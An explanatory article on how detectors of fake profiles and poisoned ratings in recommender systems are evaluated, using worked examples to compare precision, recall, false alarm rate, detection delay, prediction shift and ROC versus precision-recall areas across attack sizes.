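# Metrics for judging detectors of poisoned recommender data: precision, detection delay, prediction shift and when each is informative

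## How recommender data is poisoned and what a detector does

Recommender systems choose films, books, products or news for each user. They learn mainly from what users rate, click on and buy, so anyone who can open an account can feed them false information. Poisoning, which older papers call shilling or profile injection, means adding false users, ratings or interactions to a recommender's data to change what it recommends. Detectors are programs that search the data for these additions. Researchers judge detectors by several metrics, including precision, detection delay and prediction shift, and the choice of metric can change which of two detectors ranks higher.

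False comments on review sites could affect £23 billion of consumer spending in Britain, according to a 2018 BBC report cited in *Robust Recommender System*, a survey of the field by Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2023).

### Collaborative filtering

Most of the research concerns collaborative filtering. Its premise, as Lam and Riedl explained in *Shilling Recommender Systems for Fun and Profit* (2004), is that similar users have similar tastes, so the items that one person enjoyed will probably suit others like them. In the user-based version, the program compares Alice's ratings with those of every other user and keeps the users whose ratings correlate most strongly with hers. These are her neighbours. A common formula then estimates her rating of an unseen item by starting from her own average and adding the neighbours' opinions, weighted by similarity:

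predicted rating = Alice's average + Σ [similarity × (neighbour's rating − neighbour's average)] ÷ Σ |similarity|

The system can show Alice this number as a prediction, or it can sort the unseen items by it and recommend only those at the top of the list. Lam and Riedl treat prediction and recommendation as separate modes, because an attack may change the prediction for the 500th item on a list without changing anything Alice looks at.

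Many newer recommenders have no explicit neighbours. LightGCN, which current poisoning experiments often attack, learns a set of numbers for every user and item from the network of user-item interactions. Its recommendations to Alice still depend on other users' behaviour, so an attacker can still manipulate them.

### Fake profiles

Williams's 2006 DePaul University technical report, *Profile Injection Attack Detection for Securing Collaborative Recommender Systems*, divides a fake profile into four parts. The target item is the one the attacker wants to promote or demote, and it normally gets the highest or lowest possible rating. Filler items make the profile look like a genuine user's. Some attacks add a small set of selected items, such as bestsellers. The remaining items are unrated. Zhang and colleagues define filler slightly differently, as any item in the profile that lacks the extreme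 rating of a push or nuke attack. A detector can apply this rule without knowing the attacker's intent.

A push attack promotes the target item and a nuke attack demotes it. *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Recommender Systems* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) also describes attacks meant to degrade the recommendations as a whole. These have no target item, so metrics that track a target's rating or rank do not apply.

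Two numbers describe the scale of an attack. Attack size is the number of fake profiles as a percentage of the genuine users. Filler size is roughly the share of the catalogue that each fake profile rates as filler; in a catalogue of 1,682 films, a filler size of 3% means about 50 films. Filler size directly affects how hard an attack is to detect, because genuine users seldom rate more than a small fraction of a large catalogue, and Williams notes that profiles with very many ratings are easy to distinguish from genuine ones.

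Researchers still test detectors on three early attacks, alongside newer ones. In a random attack, the filler ratings scatter around the average of the whole database. In an average attack, each filler rating scatters around the average for that particular item. A bandwagon attack is a random attack that also gives top ratings to a few very popular items. Wang and colleagues class all three as early hand-designed methods, whose fixed patterns defenders can learn to recognise. *SemanticShield* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested its detector on random and bandwagon attacks and on four attacks that use deep learning. *TH-GNN* (Swarup, Shrivastava and Thakur, 2026) included fake profiles whose ratings and reviews come from a large language model.

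### How three fake profiles change one prediction

Williams illustrates a push attack with a hypothetical bookshop. Alice has rated four books on a scale from 1 to 5, and the recommender has to estimate her opinion of Item6. Eve, who wrote Item6, has planted three profiles that give it a 5. The table lists Alice, the four genuine users whose ratings correlate positively with hers, and Eve's profiles. It omits three genuine users whose correlation with Alice is −1.

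| | Correlation with Alice | Item1 | Item2 | Item3 | Item4 | Item5 | Item6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | – | ? |
| User2 | 0.76 | 3 | 1 | 3 | – | 1 | 2 |
| User3 | 0.72 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 1 | – | 1 |
| User4 | 0.21 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| User6 | 0.94 | 4 | 3 | – | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Attack1 | 1.00 | 5 | – | 3 | – | 2 | 5 |
| Attack2 | 0.89 | 5 | 1 | 4 | – | 2 | 5 |
| Attack3 | 0.93 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 2 | – | 5 |

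The simplest recommender copies the rating of Alice's single closest neighbour. Without Eve's profiles, that neighbour is User6, and the prediction for Item6 is 2. After Eve adds her fake profiles, the closest neighbour is Attack1, which matches Alice exactly on the two books they have both rated, and the prediction rises to 5. The recommender now suggests a book to Alice that the genuine users most like her disliked. In Williams's companion example of a nuke attack, the prediction falls from 3 to 1.

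Real systems average over more neighbours (Williams used 20), which reduces the effect. If we apply the weighted formula to everyone in the table, Alice's predicted rating is 2.47 without the fake profiles and 3.67 with them, still a shift of 1.2 points. However, the three fake profiles make up a far larger share of this small database than fake profiles would in any realistic attack.

### What the detector puts out and what the operator does

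Detectors search for traces that this kind of construction leaves. One classic feature takes the gap between each of a user's ratings and the item's average, divides it by the number of ratings the item has, and averages the result over the profile, so an unusual rating counts for more when the item has few ratings. Another is the average correlation between a profile and its closest neighbours. Williams expects fake profiles to resemble their neighbours more than genuine users do, but Zhang and colleagues write that attackers typically score lower. Among newer detectors, the system of Li and colleagues uses a language model to assess from the titles and descriptions of a user's items whether they look like a real person's choices. Swarup and colleagues combine the network of users, reviews and items with the text of the reviews and the timing of each user's activity.

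Such evidence is seldom conclusive for a single profile. Collaborative filtering is valuable partly because it serves people with unusual tastes, and Williams points out that an eccentric user can be hard to tell from a fake one.

Most detectors score each user and flag those whose score crosses a threshold. The detector by Swarup and colleagues gives scores between 0 and 1 and flags users above 0.5. In one version of the system by Li and colleagues, a language model scores each suspicious user from 1 to 5, with higher scores for users more likely to be genuine, and the system flags anyone below 3. They also fine-tuned a smaller model that outputs only a label, real or fake, so the operator has no score on which to set a threshold.

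Other detectors monitor items. Williams describes one that uses a control chart, a tool from manufacturing. It calculates the range in which the average ratings of comparable items normally fall and raises an alarm when an item's average is outside that range. A related method divides an item's history into time windows and looks for one in which the mean rating suddenly jumps. Still others search for groups of profiles that behave too much alike or concentrate on the same target. Williams notes that a thousand profiles that fit the pattern of an average attack and share a target are probably not a coincidence, although a single matching profile may be.

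A detector that flags the right item has found the attack, but it has not separated the fake raters from the genuine people who rated that item in the same week. Its precision, the share of its flags that are correct, is therefore not comparable with that of a detector that flags users.

The operator decides separately how to respond to an alarm. They can remove the flagged profiles before the recommender uses them, which gave Williams the best results. A milder response is to discount the profiles by multiplying each one's similarity by one minus the estimated probability that it is fake, so a profile with a probability of 0.8 keeps a fifth of its similarity weight. Zhang and colleagues describe detectors that work while the recommender is training and similarly reduce the weight of suspect users. If the alarm concerns an item or a time window, it does not yet identify which profiles are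 fake, and the operator may have to investigate the recent ratings or freeze them until someone has checked them. A mistaken flag does little harm if it leads to an inspection, but if it leads to removal, a genuine user's ratings no longer influence the recommendations.

Some defences make the recommender itself less sensitive to bad data instead of flagging users. Wang and colleagues group these methods under the name "robust training". Precision can't be calculated without flags, but a researcher can still measure how far the attack moves the predictions.

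### The standard experiment

Operators rarely know for certain which of their users are fake, so researchers usually test detectors on attacks they stage themselves. The most familiar data for these tests are the public datasets of ratings from MovieLens, a film recommendation site run by the GroupLens group at the University of Minnesota. The researcher treats the existing users as genuine, though some may not be, adds generated fake profiles to the data, runs the detector on the mixture and compares its flags with the list of planted accounts. To measure harm as well, the researcher records the recommender's output before and after the injection, and again after the defence has acted.

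| Experiment | Genuine users | Fake profiles | Target items | Length of a fake profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lam and Riedl | 7,463 | 25, 50 or 100 | 22 | every film in the database |
| Williams | 943 | about 10 at an attack size of 1%; size varied | 50, one at a time | varied |
| Li and colleagues, MovieLens data | 6,040 | 1%, or about 60 | 5 | same as the average genuine user |
| Swarup and colleagues, MovieLens data | 6,040 | 0.5%, 1% or 5% | 5 | 10% of the catalogue |

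The results from 2004 and 2006 concern recommenders and attacks that the field has moved beyond. Lam and Riedl were studying the attacks and did not try to hide their fake profiles, so catching profiles like theirs is an easy test for a detector. The experiments of 2025 and 2026 follow the same steps, but they attack LightGCN and use shopping data as well as film data. They are also much larger. Swarup and colleagues made 720 runs, covering every combination of four datasets, five attacks, three attack sizes, four detectors and three random seeds. A run can still contain few fakes. There are about 30 at an attack size of 0.5% on the MovieLens data, so catching one more or one fewer changes the share caught by over three percentage points.

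### Three questions about a detector

Precision, recall and the false alarm rate measure how well a detector identifies fake data by comparing its flags with the labels. Detection delay measures how soon the operator notices the attack, as the time, or the number of profiles or ratings, between the start of the attack and the alarm. Researchers measure the harm by prediction shift, the average change in the predicted ratings of the target items, and by the hit rate of a target item, the share of users whose recommendation list contains that item.

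In Alice's case, these measures can give very different results. Suppose a detector flags Attack2 and Attack3 but misses Attack1. It has caught two of the three fakes and flagged no genuine users, but a recommender that copies the closest neighbour still predicts a 5. Now suppose it catches only Attack1. The closest remaining neighbour is User6, with a similarity of 0.94 against 0.93 for Attack3, so the prediction returns to 2 even though two fakes are still in the data. A detector that catches all three fakes a week after Alice has bought the book has a perfect detection count, but it was too late to affect her purchase.

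In a larger example, which makes the arithmetic easier, an attacker adds 100 fake profiles to a film site with 10,000 genuine users. Each fake profile gives the same target film the highest rating and also rates some filler films. The attack size is 1%, as in the experiment by Li and colleagues, and the database now holds 10,100 profiles. The attack is staged, so the researcher knows which 100 profiles are fake. The detector receives the ratings without the labels that mark profiles as fake or genuine, and it returns a list of flagged profiles.

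## Precision, recall and false alarm rate

### The four counts

Suppose the list contains 195 profiles, 95 of them fake and 100 genuine. The researcher compares the list with the labels and sorts all 10,100 profiles into four groups. Statisticians call the table of these four counts a confusion matrix.

| | Fake profiles | Genuine users | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 true positives | 100 false positives | 195 |
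| Not flagged | 5 false negatives | 9,900 true negatives | 9,905 |
| Total | 100 | 10,000 | 10,100 |

The usual metrics are ratios of the numbers of true positives (TP), false positives (FP), true negatives (TN) and false negatives (FN).

| Metric | Formula | Other names | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | TP ÷ (TP + FP) | positive predictive value | 48.7% |
| Recall | TP ÷ (TP + FN) | detection rate, sensitivity, true positive rate | 95% |
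| False alarm rate | FP ÷ (FP + TN) | false positive rate | 1% |
| Specificity | TN ÷ (TN + FP) | one minus the false alarm rate | 99% |
| F-measure | 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) | F1-score | 64.4% |

More than half of the users this detector flags are genuine, even though it catches 95% of the fakes and flags only 1% of the genuine users.

The F-measure is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. It lies closer to the lower of the two, so a detector with 95% recall and 9% precision has an F-measure of about 16%. The table uses the version that weights precision and recall equally, although some variants give one more weight.

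Accuracy, the share of all profiles that the detector classifies correctly, is of little use when fakes are rare. The detector in the example correctly classifies 9,995 of the 10,100 profiles, or 98.96%. A program that never flags any profile correctly classifies 10,000 of them, or 99.01%.

Recall alone is easy to inflate, because a detector that flags every user catches every fake. Li and colleagues tested GAGE, which looks for groups of attackers, against a bandwagon attack on MovieLens data. It caught all the fakes but also flagged 23% of the genuine users. The attack size was 1%, so only about one flag in 24 was correct.

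### Names for the same quantity

Recall, the share of fakes that the detector flags, goes by several names. Williams called it "sensitivity". Li and colleagues call it "detection rate", as does *Detecting Abnormal Profiles in Collaborative Filtering Recommender Systems* (Yang, 2015). *AlignPoison* (2026), which proposes an attack, uses "true positive rate", and *Autoencoder-Based Poisoning Attack Detection in Graph Recommender Systems* (Zhou, Zhao and Zhang, 2025) uses "recall".

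The false alarm rate is the share of genuine users who set off an alarm, which is 1% in the example. The term is ambiguous because in everyday English it could also mean the share of alarms that are false, which is 51%. Statisticians call that share the false discovery rate, and it equals one minus precision. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) avoids the ambiguity by defining the false positive rate as the probability of a flag given that the person is innocent.

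Research on network security has the same problem. Stefan Axelsson argued in 2000 that an intrusion detector is effective only if it has a low false alarm rate, by which he meant the false positive rate. According to *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022), researchers still had no clear understanding of how low this rate needs to be. Most of the machine-learning detectors it reviewed had false alarm rates of about one in a hundred, with rare exceptions as low as one in a thousand.

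The denominator shows how a paper defines false alarm rate. Yang and Li and colleagues both divide by the number of genuine users, so their false alarm rates are the same quantity.

### How attack size determines precision

Precision depends partly on the detector and partly on how many fakes there are to find. Let G be the number of genuine users, a the attack size as a fraction, r the recall and f the false alarm rate. The data then contain aG fakes. The detector flags raG of them, along with fG genuine users, so

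precision = raG ÷ (raG + fG) = ra ÷ (ra + f)

The number of genuine users cancels out, so the ratio of correct flags to false ones is the attack size multiplied by r ÷ f. In the example, r ÷ f is 95, meaning a fake is 95 times as likely as a genuine user to be flagged. But there are 100 genuine users for every fake, so false flags slightly outnumber correct ones.

The next table shows how the same detector, with 95% recall and a 1% false alarm rate, performs against attacks of four sizes on the film site. The counts are averages, so they can include fractions.

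| Fake profiles | Attack size | Fakes flagged | Genuine users flagged | Precision | F-measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.05% | 4.75 | 100 | 5% | 9% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 9.5 | 100 | 9% | 16% |
| 100 | 1% | 95 | 100 | 49% | 64% |
| 1,000 | 10% | 950 | 100 | 90% | 93% |

The detector is the same in every row. *IndirectAD* (2025) includes measurements of an attack as small as the one in the top row, with five fake users, or an attack size of 0.05%. If nobody is attacking, every flag is false and precision is zero, but the false alarm rate is still 1%.

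By the same formula, to reach 90% precision with recall unchanged, the detector could flag at most about 11 of the 10,000 genuine users if there were 100 fakes, and only one genuine user if there were ten.

Precision has to be compared with what random guessing would achieve. If a detector flags profiles at random, its recall equals its false alarm rate, and its precision equals the share of fakes in the data. One test set in *Auditing Representation-Space Fraud Detection* (Swarup, Shrivastava and Thakur, 2026) had 27 fakes among 571 profiles, so random flags would be right 4.7% of the time. A precision of 20% would be well above chance on those data but far below it on data in which half the profiles are fake.

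*AlignPoison* tests a detector at roughly this level. Fraudulent Action Propagation, which Yongfeng Zhang and others published in 2015, caught between 0.0% and 1.2% of the fakes at a threshold that flagged 1% of the genuine users. Random flagging would have caught about 1%. Li and colleagues, who call the same detector CBS, tested it against six other attacks on MovieLens data. It caught 95% of the fakes on average with a false alarm rate of 1.59%, so recall depends on the attack as well as the detector.

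*Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) links the effect of attack size to the base-rate fallacy, the mistake of judging evidence while ignoring how common something is. It cites Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015) as showing that precision-based summaries change with prevalence, while summaries based on ROC curves, which plot recall against the false alarm rate, do not.

Precision figures from studies with different attack sizes are therefore not comparable, and neither are F-measures. Even within one study, the effect of attack size can be mistaken for a property of the detector or the attack. Zhou and colleagues trained their detector, AutoDAP, once and tested it at attack sizes from 1% to 20%. It caught every fake at every size, and its precision varied less between repeated tests as the attacks grew. Larger attacks would steady the precision of almost any detector, though Zhou and colleagues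 interpret the result as a sign of AutoDAP's reliability. If a detector catches all of ten fakes, a single false flag lowers its precision from 100% to 91%, compared with 99.5% if it catches all of 200.

Zhou and colleagues also noticed that a rival detector, Pop-SAD, lost precision when the attack was small, and they attribute this to how closely the fakes imitate the users around them. That may be part of the reason, but any detector with a constant false alarm rate would lose precision as attacks get smaller. This effect could also explain the low precision at small attack sizes that Yang criticises in an earlier detector.

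The formula only approximates precision at a new attack size, because recall and the false alarm rate can also change. In Williams's experiments, recall for random, average and bandwagon attacks slowly declined as the attacks grew, while specificity rose slightly. Williams attributes this to large attacks changing what counts as normal in the database, which makes the fakes less conspicuous and keeps some eccentric genuine users from being flagged. For a segment attack, which targets fans of a particular kind of film, recall was very poor at an attack size of 0.5% and rose as the attack grew. Yang's detector also missed more fakes when the attack was small. In cases like these, precision at small attack sizes is even lower than the formula predicts.

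### Applying the formula to published results

Neither Yang nor Li and colleagues report precision, but a reader can calculate it from the figures they do report.

Yang's detector uses how a user rates items to estimate what kinds of items the user would rate, and flags the user if the estimate is too far off. In a test on half of the 943 users in a MovieLens dataset, it caught 91.2% of the fakes in a nuke attack, with a false alarm rate of 11.7%. The attack size was 12.5%, far larger than in most of the experiments described so far. With about 59 fakes among 473 genuine users, the detector would flag about 54 fakes and 55 genuine users.

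SemanticShield, the fine-tuned language model of Li and colleagues, is ten years newer. Against the six kinds of attack in its training data, it caught on average 100% of the fakes on MovieLens, 99.44% on the news dataset MIND and 99.72% on Amazon clothing data. Its false alarm rates averaged 0.07%, 0.24% and 0.51%. The results were nearly as good for GOAT and FedRecAttack, two attacks that Li and colleagues held out of training. The table gives these results and Yang's, with the precision that each pair of detection and false alarm rates would produce at both studies' attack sizes.

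| Detector and data | Attack | Recall | False alarm rate | Precision at attack size 1% | Precision at attack size 12.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, MovieLens | GOAT | 100% | 0.07% | 93% | 99% |
| Li and colleagues, MovieLens | FedRecAttack | 100% | 0.10% | 91% | 99% |
| Li and colleagues, MIND | GOAT | 100% | 0.25% | 80% | 98% |
| Li and colleagues, MIND | FedRecAttack | 98.33% | 0.23% | 81% | 98% |
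| Li and colleagues, clothing | GOAT | 96.67% | 0.51% | 65% | 96% |
| Li and colleagues, clothing | FedRecAttack | 98.33% | 0.51% | 66% | 96% |
| Yang, MovieLens | bandwagon (nuke) | 91.2% | 11.7% | 7% | 49% |

At an attack size of 1%, Yang's precision is 7%, compared with 65% for clothing. The gap would look much smaller if each study had reported precision at its own attack size, with Yang's at 49% and clothing still at 65%. Almost all of the gap at 1% comes from the false alarm rate. Yang's false alarm rate is at least 22 times as high as any of SemanticShield's, while the recall figures in the table are within nine percentage points of one another.

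The newer study's attack size may not be 1% on all three datasets. A 1% attack means about 60 fakes on the MovieLens data, 500 on MIND, which has 50,000 users, and about 106 on the clothing data, which has 10,560. But all of SemanticShield's detection rates are multiples of one sixtieth (98.33% is 59 out of 60, and 96.67% is 58 out of 60), and neither 500 nor 106 fakes could produce those percentages. Perhaps Li and colleagues tested on smaller samples of MIND and the clothing data, in which case the attack size is still 1% and the table is right. If they instead added 60 fakes to the full datasets, the attack sizes were 0.12% and 0.57%. Precision against GOAT would then be about 32% on MIND instead of 80%, and about 52% on the clothing data instead of 65%.

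The small number of fakes also limits how much a perfect score can establish. A detector that misses one fake in 20 on average would still catch all 60 about 5% of the time, if its misses are independent.

### Specificity for removal, precision for review

Williams used precision and recall in earlier work, but in 2006 replaced them with specificity and sensitivity for detectors that flag profiles. Sensitivity is the same as recall, so the only real change was from precision to specificity. Williams's reason was that a recommender needs its genuine users, and specificity measures the share of them that the detector leaves unflagged, which precision does not.

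Yang's detector and the one in the running example both have a precision of about 49%. But if the operator removes every flagged profile, the site loses 1% of its genuine users with the example detector and 11.7% with Yang's. On a site with 10,000 genuine users, that is 100 people compared with 1,170.

Reporting recall alongside precision does not solve the problem. When Zhou and colleagues applied AutoDAP to Amazon data after training it only on MovieLens, its precision was 30.6% and its recall 31.4%. Rearranging the earlier formula gives

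false alarm rate = recall × attack size × (1 − precision) ÷ precision

With these figures, the false alarm rate would be 0.7% at an attack size of 1% but 36% at an attack size of 50%. An operator could probably tolerate the first rate but not the second.

Specificity can also make a detector look better than it is. For push attacks at an attack size of 1%, Williams reported specificities of about 97% to 99% and concluded that the detector misclassified very few genuine profiles. That is true as a share of genuine users, but even with perfect recall, precision would be only 25% at a specificity of 97% and 50% at 99%.

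This matters to a reviewer who checks flags one by one. If each check takes ten minutes, the reviewer in the running example spends about 32 hours on 195 flags and finds 95 fakes. If the attacker has added only ten fakes, the reviewer spends about 18 hours on 110 flags and finds nine or ten. The specificity is 99% in both cases, but the time per fake found rises from about 20 minutes to nearly two hours. Reviewers who find that most flags are wrong may also stop taking them seriously.

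Williams accepted this argument for other kinds of detector. In the same report, Williams returned to precision and recall for methods that flag items or time windows, because those flags raise suspicion without excluding anyone from the recommender's data. Williams considered precision the better measure of how informative such a flag is.

An operator who removes profiles automatically should look first at the false alarm rate, and one who employs reviewers should look at precision for the attack sizes they expect. Researchers can serve both by publishing recall, the false alarm rate and the numbers of fake and genuine users, since precision at any attack size can be calculated from these. The F-measure is a poor substitute because it depends on attack size and weights missed fakes and false flags equally, regardless of how much harm each does to the operator. Zhou and colleagues chose AutoDAP's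 threshold to maximise the F-measure on validation data with 200 fakes and at most 1,000 genuine users. With so many fakes, false alarms have little effect on precision, so the same threshold may flag too many genuine users on a site where fakes are rare.

### Users, ratings, items and time windows

All these calculations count users. A detector can instead flag ratings, items, time windows, groups of users or item descriptions, which changes every figure even when the attack is the same.

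In the running example, suppose 400 users have rated the target film and 100 of them are fake. A control chart flags the film for its unusual average rating and flags no other film, so it is perfect as a detector of items. The operator then runs a second program to find the fake users among the 400, and it flags 12, ten of whom are fake. Alternatively, the operator could treat all 400 as suspects.

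| What the researcher counts | Precision | Recall | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items: the target film | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Users: the 12 whom the second program picks out | 83% | 10% | 0.02% |
| Users: all 400 raters of the film | 25% | 100% | 3% |

A paper could report any of these rows as its detection performance. The top row would mislead an operator who wants to remove the fakes, because 90 of the 100 remain in the data after the second program has run.

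Recall computed over ratings also depends on which ratings count as fake. If 100 fake profiles each rate the target and 49 filler films, they add 5,000 ratings. A detector that deletes only the 100 ratings of the target has a recall of 2% if all 5,000 count as fake, and 100% if only the ratings of the target do. Shams and Leith (2023), in *Attack Detection Using Item Vector Shift in Matrix Factorisation Recommenders*, count blocks of new ratings for an item. Their detection rate is the share of fake blocks that the detector flags, and their false alarm rate is the share of genuine blocks that it flags. The system discards the ratings in a flagged block, but the users keep their accounts and still receive recommendations. A genuine user therefore loses one rating to a false alarm, compared with a whole profile in Williams's system, so equal false alarm rates in the two studies would not mean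 equal damage.

Williams divided the MovieLens ratings into 72 three-day windows and spread each attack over as many as 20 of them. A true positive was a window that the method correctly marked as under attack. If an attack fills 20 windows and the detector flags two, its recall is 10%, even though the operator has already learned that the item is under attack.

The base-rate problem applies to these units as well. Williams's item experiment measured false positives on a set of unattacked films, then attacked every film in the set to measure true positives, which gives attacked and unattacked films equal weight. Recall reached 100% for three of the five categories of film at an attack size of 3%. With perfect recall and a false alarm rate of, say, 5%, precision in such a test would be about 95%. But if the attacker targeted one film in the full catalogue of 1,682, the same detector would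 flag about 84 unattacked films as well as the attacked one, and its precision would be about 1%. The relevant base rate is the share of films under attack, and the number of fake users per film affects precision only through recall.

For groups, the researcher also has to decide how much of a group must be fake before a flag counts as correct. Suppose a detector flags one group containing 60 of the example's 100 fakes and 20 genuine users. If a majority is enough, the flag is correct and precision is 100%. Counting individual users instead gives 75% precision and 60% recall. For a detector that screens item descriptions for manipulated wording, the unit counted is a text, so the base rate is the share of texts that an attacker has altered.

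### Unequal influence and time

A confusion matrix gives every fake profile the same weight. But in Alice's bookshop, one fake did more harm than the other two together, so a detector with modest recall can still prevent much of the harm if it catches the most harmful fakes. Williams compared the classifier with an older algorithm by Chirita and others, which caught fewer fakes but still cut the shift in predicted ratings by half or more against small average attacks.

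Shams and Leith found that their method failed to detect attacks smaller than 1%. They explain that the method measures how far new ratings move the recommender's internal description of an item, and such small attacks barely move it. This is a complete failure when measured by recall, but it may not matter to an operator who cares only about the recommendations.

The confusion matrix also gives genuine users equal weight, so removing someone who has rated 800 films counts the same as removing someone who has rated 20.

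Finally, the counts do not record when the detector raised its flags, so precision and recall are the same whether it catches the 95 fakes on the day they arrive or a month later.

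## Comparing detectors across alarm thresholds

The number of flags in the running example, 195, depends on where the operator sets the threshold. A lower threshold catches more fakes but also flags more genuine users, so each precision or recall figure applies to only one threshold. If one paper reports 95% recall with a 1% false alarm rate and another reports 80% recall with a 0.2% false alarm rate, the two results could come from the same detector at different thresholds.

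Researchers can avoid this problem by judging how well a detector ranks the profiles, but this requires scores. The label-only model of Li and colleagues has one recall and one false alarm rate on each test. Their version with scores from 1 to 5 allows only a few thresholds and leaves many profiles tied. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015) show in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* that when scores are tied, performance curves depend on how the plotting software treats the ties. A detector looks better if the software puts the fake profiles first within each tie.

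### Four measures of one ranked list

Suppose a detector ranks 14 profiles from most to least suspicious, and four of them are fake. Each row of the table shows the results if the operator flags the profile in that row and every profile above it.

| Rank | Profile | Recall | False alarm rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | fake | 25% | 0% | 100% |
| 2 | genuine | 25% | 10% | 50% |
| 3 | fake | 50% | 10% | 67% |
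| 4 | fake | 75% | 10% | 75% |
| 5 | genuine | 75% | 20% | 60% |
| 6 | genuine | 75% | 30% | 50% |
| 7 | fake | 100% | 30% | 57% |
| 8–14 | genuine | 100% | 40% to 100% | 50% to 29% |

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots recall against the false alarm rate at every threshold. The area under it is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for a random one. This area also equals the probability that a randomly chosen fake ranks above a randomly chosen genuine user, so it is easy to calculate by hand. The four fakes and ten genuine users form 40 pairs. The fakes outrank 10, 9, 9 and 7 genuine users, so the detector orders 35 pairs correctly and its ROC area is 0.875.

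One common way to calculate the area under a precision-recall curve is to average the precision at each rank where a fake appears. Here, the average of 100%, 67%, 75% and 57% is 0.747. Software that joins the points with straight lines can get the area wrong because precision does not change linearly between two thresholds, as Saito and Rehmsmeier explain.

Recall at a fixed false alarm rate evaluates each detector at a single threshold, set to give the same false alarm rate for every detector. If the operator accepts a false alarm rate of 10%, the detector can flag one of the ten genuine users, so it can flag everyone down to rank 4, where recall is 75%. With more genuine users, researchers usually choose a much lower rate, such as 1%.

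Top-k precision, the share of the k most suspicious profiles that are fake, suits an operator whose reviewers have time for a fixed number of checks. If three of the top four profiles are fake, precision at k = 4 is 75%. When k is larger than the number of fakes, even a perfect detector scores below 100%. With ten fakes and k = 50, the highest possible score is 20%.

Now suppose we replace each genuine user in the list with ten who have the same score, and leave the four fakes and their scores unchanged.

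| Measure | 4 fakes, 10 genuine users | 4 fakes, 100 genuine users |
|---|---|---|
| ROC area | 0.875 | 0.875 |
| Recall at a 10% false alarm rate | 75% | 75% |
| Precision-recall area | 0.747 | 0.379 |
| Precision among the top 4 | 75% | 25% |
| Precision of random flags | 29% | 4% |

The first two measures do not change, because they treat fake and genuine profiles separately. The precision-recall area and the top-4 precision fall because more genuine users now rank above most of the fakes.

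### The dispute over class imbalance

Data are imbalanced when one class far outnumbers the other, as genuine users do on most sites. Saito and Rehmsmeier argue that ROC curves can mislead readers when data are imbalanced. In their example, a classifier has 60% recall and 60% specificity on two sets of 20 cases. Its point on the ROC plot is the same for both sets, but its precision is 60% when ten of the cases are positive and 33% when only five are. They think people see a high specificity and wrongly assume that most flags are correct. A precision-recall curve shows the share of correct flags directly.

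However, the precision-recall area, like precision itself, has no fixed baseline. A random ranking scores 0.5 if half the profiles are fake and about 0.01 at an attack size of 1%. Fourure, Javaid and colleagues (2021), in *Anomaly Detection*, therefore recommend the ROC area for comparing results from test sets with different shares of anomalies.

A more general reply comes from McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*. They reject the common claim that the precision-recall area is the better way to compare models whenever positives are rare. Their argument starts by writing the two areas in the same form. Set the threshold at the score of each fake in turn, and let f be the false alarm rate and q the share of all profiles flagged at that threshold. Then, averaging over the fakes,

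ROC area = 1 − average of f

precision-recall area = 1 − (share of profiles that are genuine) × average of (f ÷ q)

In the list of 14, f is 0%, 10%, 10% and 30% at the four fakes. These average 12.5%, which again gives an ROC area of 0.875. Calculating the precision-recall area involves dividing each f by q, which is small near the top of the list, so false alarms there count for more.

McDermott and colleagues then ask how much each area improves when a detector corrects one mistake, meaning a genuine user ranked directly above a fake. The example list has two such mistakes. Correcting either one, by swapping ranks 2 and 3 or ranks 6 and 7, raises the ROC area from 0.875 to 0.9. But the precision-recall area rises by 0.083 for the first swap and only 0.024 for the second. They prove that, in general, every such correction raises the ROC area by the same amount, while corrections at higher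 scores raise the precision-recall area more.

McDermott and colleagues conclude that the choice of metric should depend on how people will use the scores. If false flags are a serious problem and only the highest scores lead to action, it makes sense to favour corrections among the highest scores. If missed fakes are the worse error, corrections among lower scores matter more, and the precision-recall area gives them too little weight, however rare the fakes are. When nobody knows how the model will be used, they see no reason to value one correction over another, which favours the ROC area.

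They also found that the precision-recall area can favour groups in which positives are more common. They simulated two groups, one with 5% positives and the other with 1%, and repeatedly chose from several random changes to the ranking. Choosing the change with the highest precision-recall area improved the ranking within the first group but worsened it within the second, while choosing by ROC area improved both. Tests on four real datasets gave mixed results where the two groups had similar rates of positives, and clearer support where the rates were further apart. On a recommender site, the groups might be new and old accounts. If most fakes use new accounts, a developer who selects detectors by precision-recall area could end up with one that is worse at finding the few old accounts that attackers have bought.

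The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. Saito and Rehmsmeier are mostly concerned with what readers will conclude from a plot, and McDermott and colleagues with which model people will select using a metric. An operator could accept both arguments and still find neither area under the curve very useful. False alarm rates between 0% and 1% take up only a hundredth of the width of a ROC plot, so a detector could miss every fake in that range and still have an area of almost 0.99. Yet a site that removes profiles automatically may always operate in that range. Arp and colleagues (2020), in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, say it is a common mistake to use performance measures that ignore the need for a low false alarm rate.

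The area under the precision-recall curve gives more weight to the top of the list, but unless fakes are as rare in the test data as on an operator's site, it doesn't reflect the precision that operator would get.

### A high area with very low recall

Semenov, Mikhav and colleagues (2026), in *Phase-Dynamic Model of User Interactions for Protecting Recommender Systems from Poisoning Attacks*, report both the area under the precision-recall curve and recall at a 1% false alarm rate. Their detector treats short stretches of a user's activity as a signal that changes over time and measures, for example, how often the behaviour returns to an earlier pattern. They compared these dynamic features with a baseline of ordinary statistics and with a combination of both, averaging over ten runs. The last column applies the formula from the previous section to an attack size of 1%, assuming recall stays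 the same.

| Features | Precision-recall area | Recall at a 1% false alarm rate | Precision at an attack size of 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical baseline | 0.723 | 2.9% | 2.8% |
| Dynamic | 0.831 | 22.0% | 18.0% |
| Combined | 0.872 | 29.1% | 22.5% |

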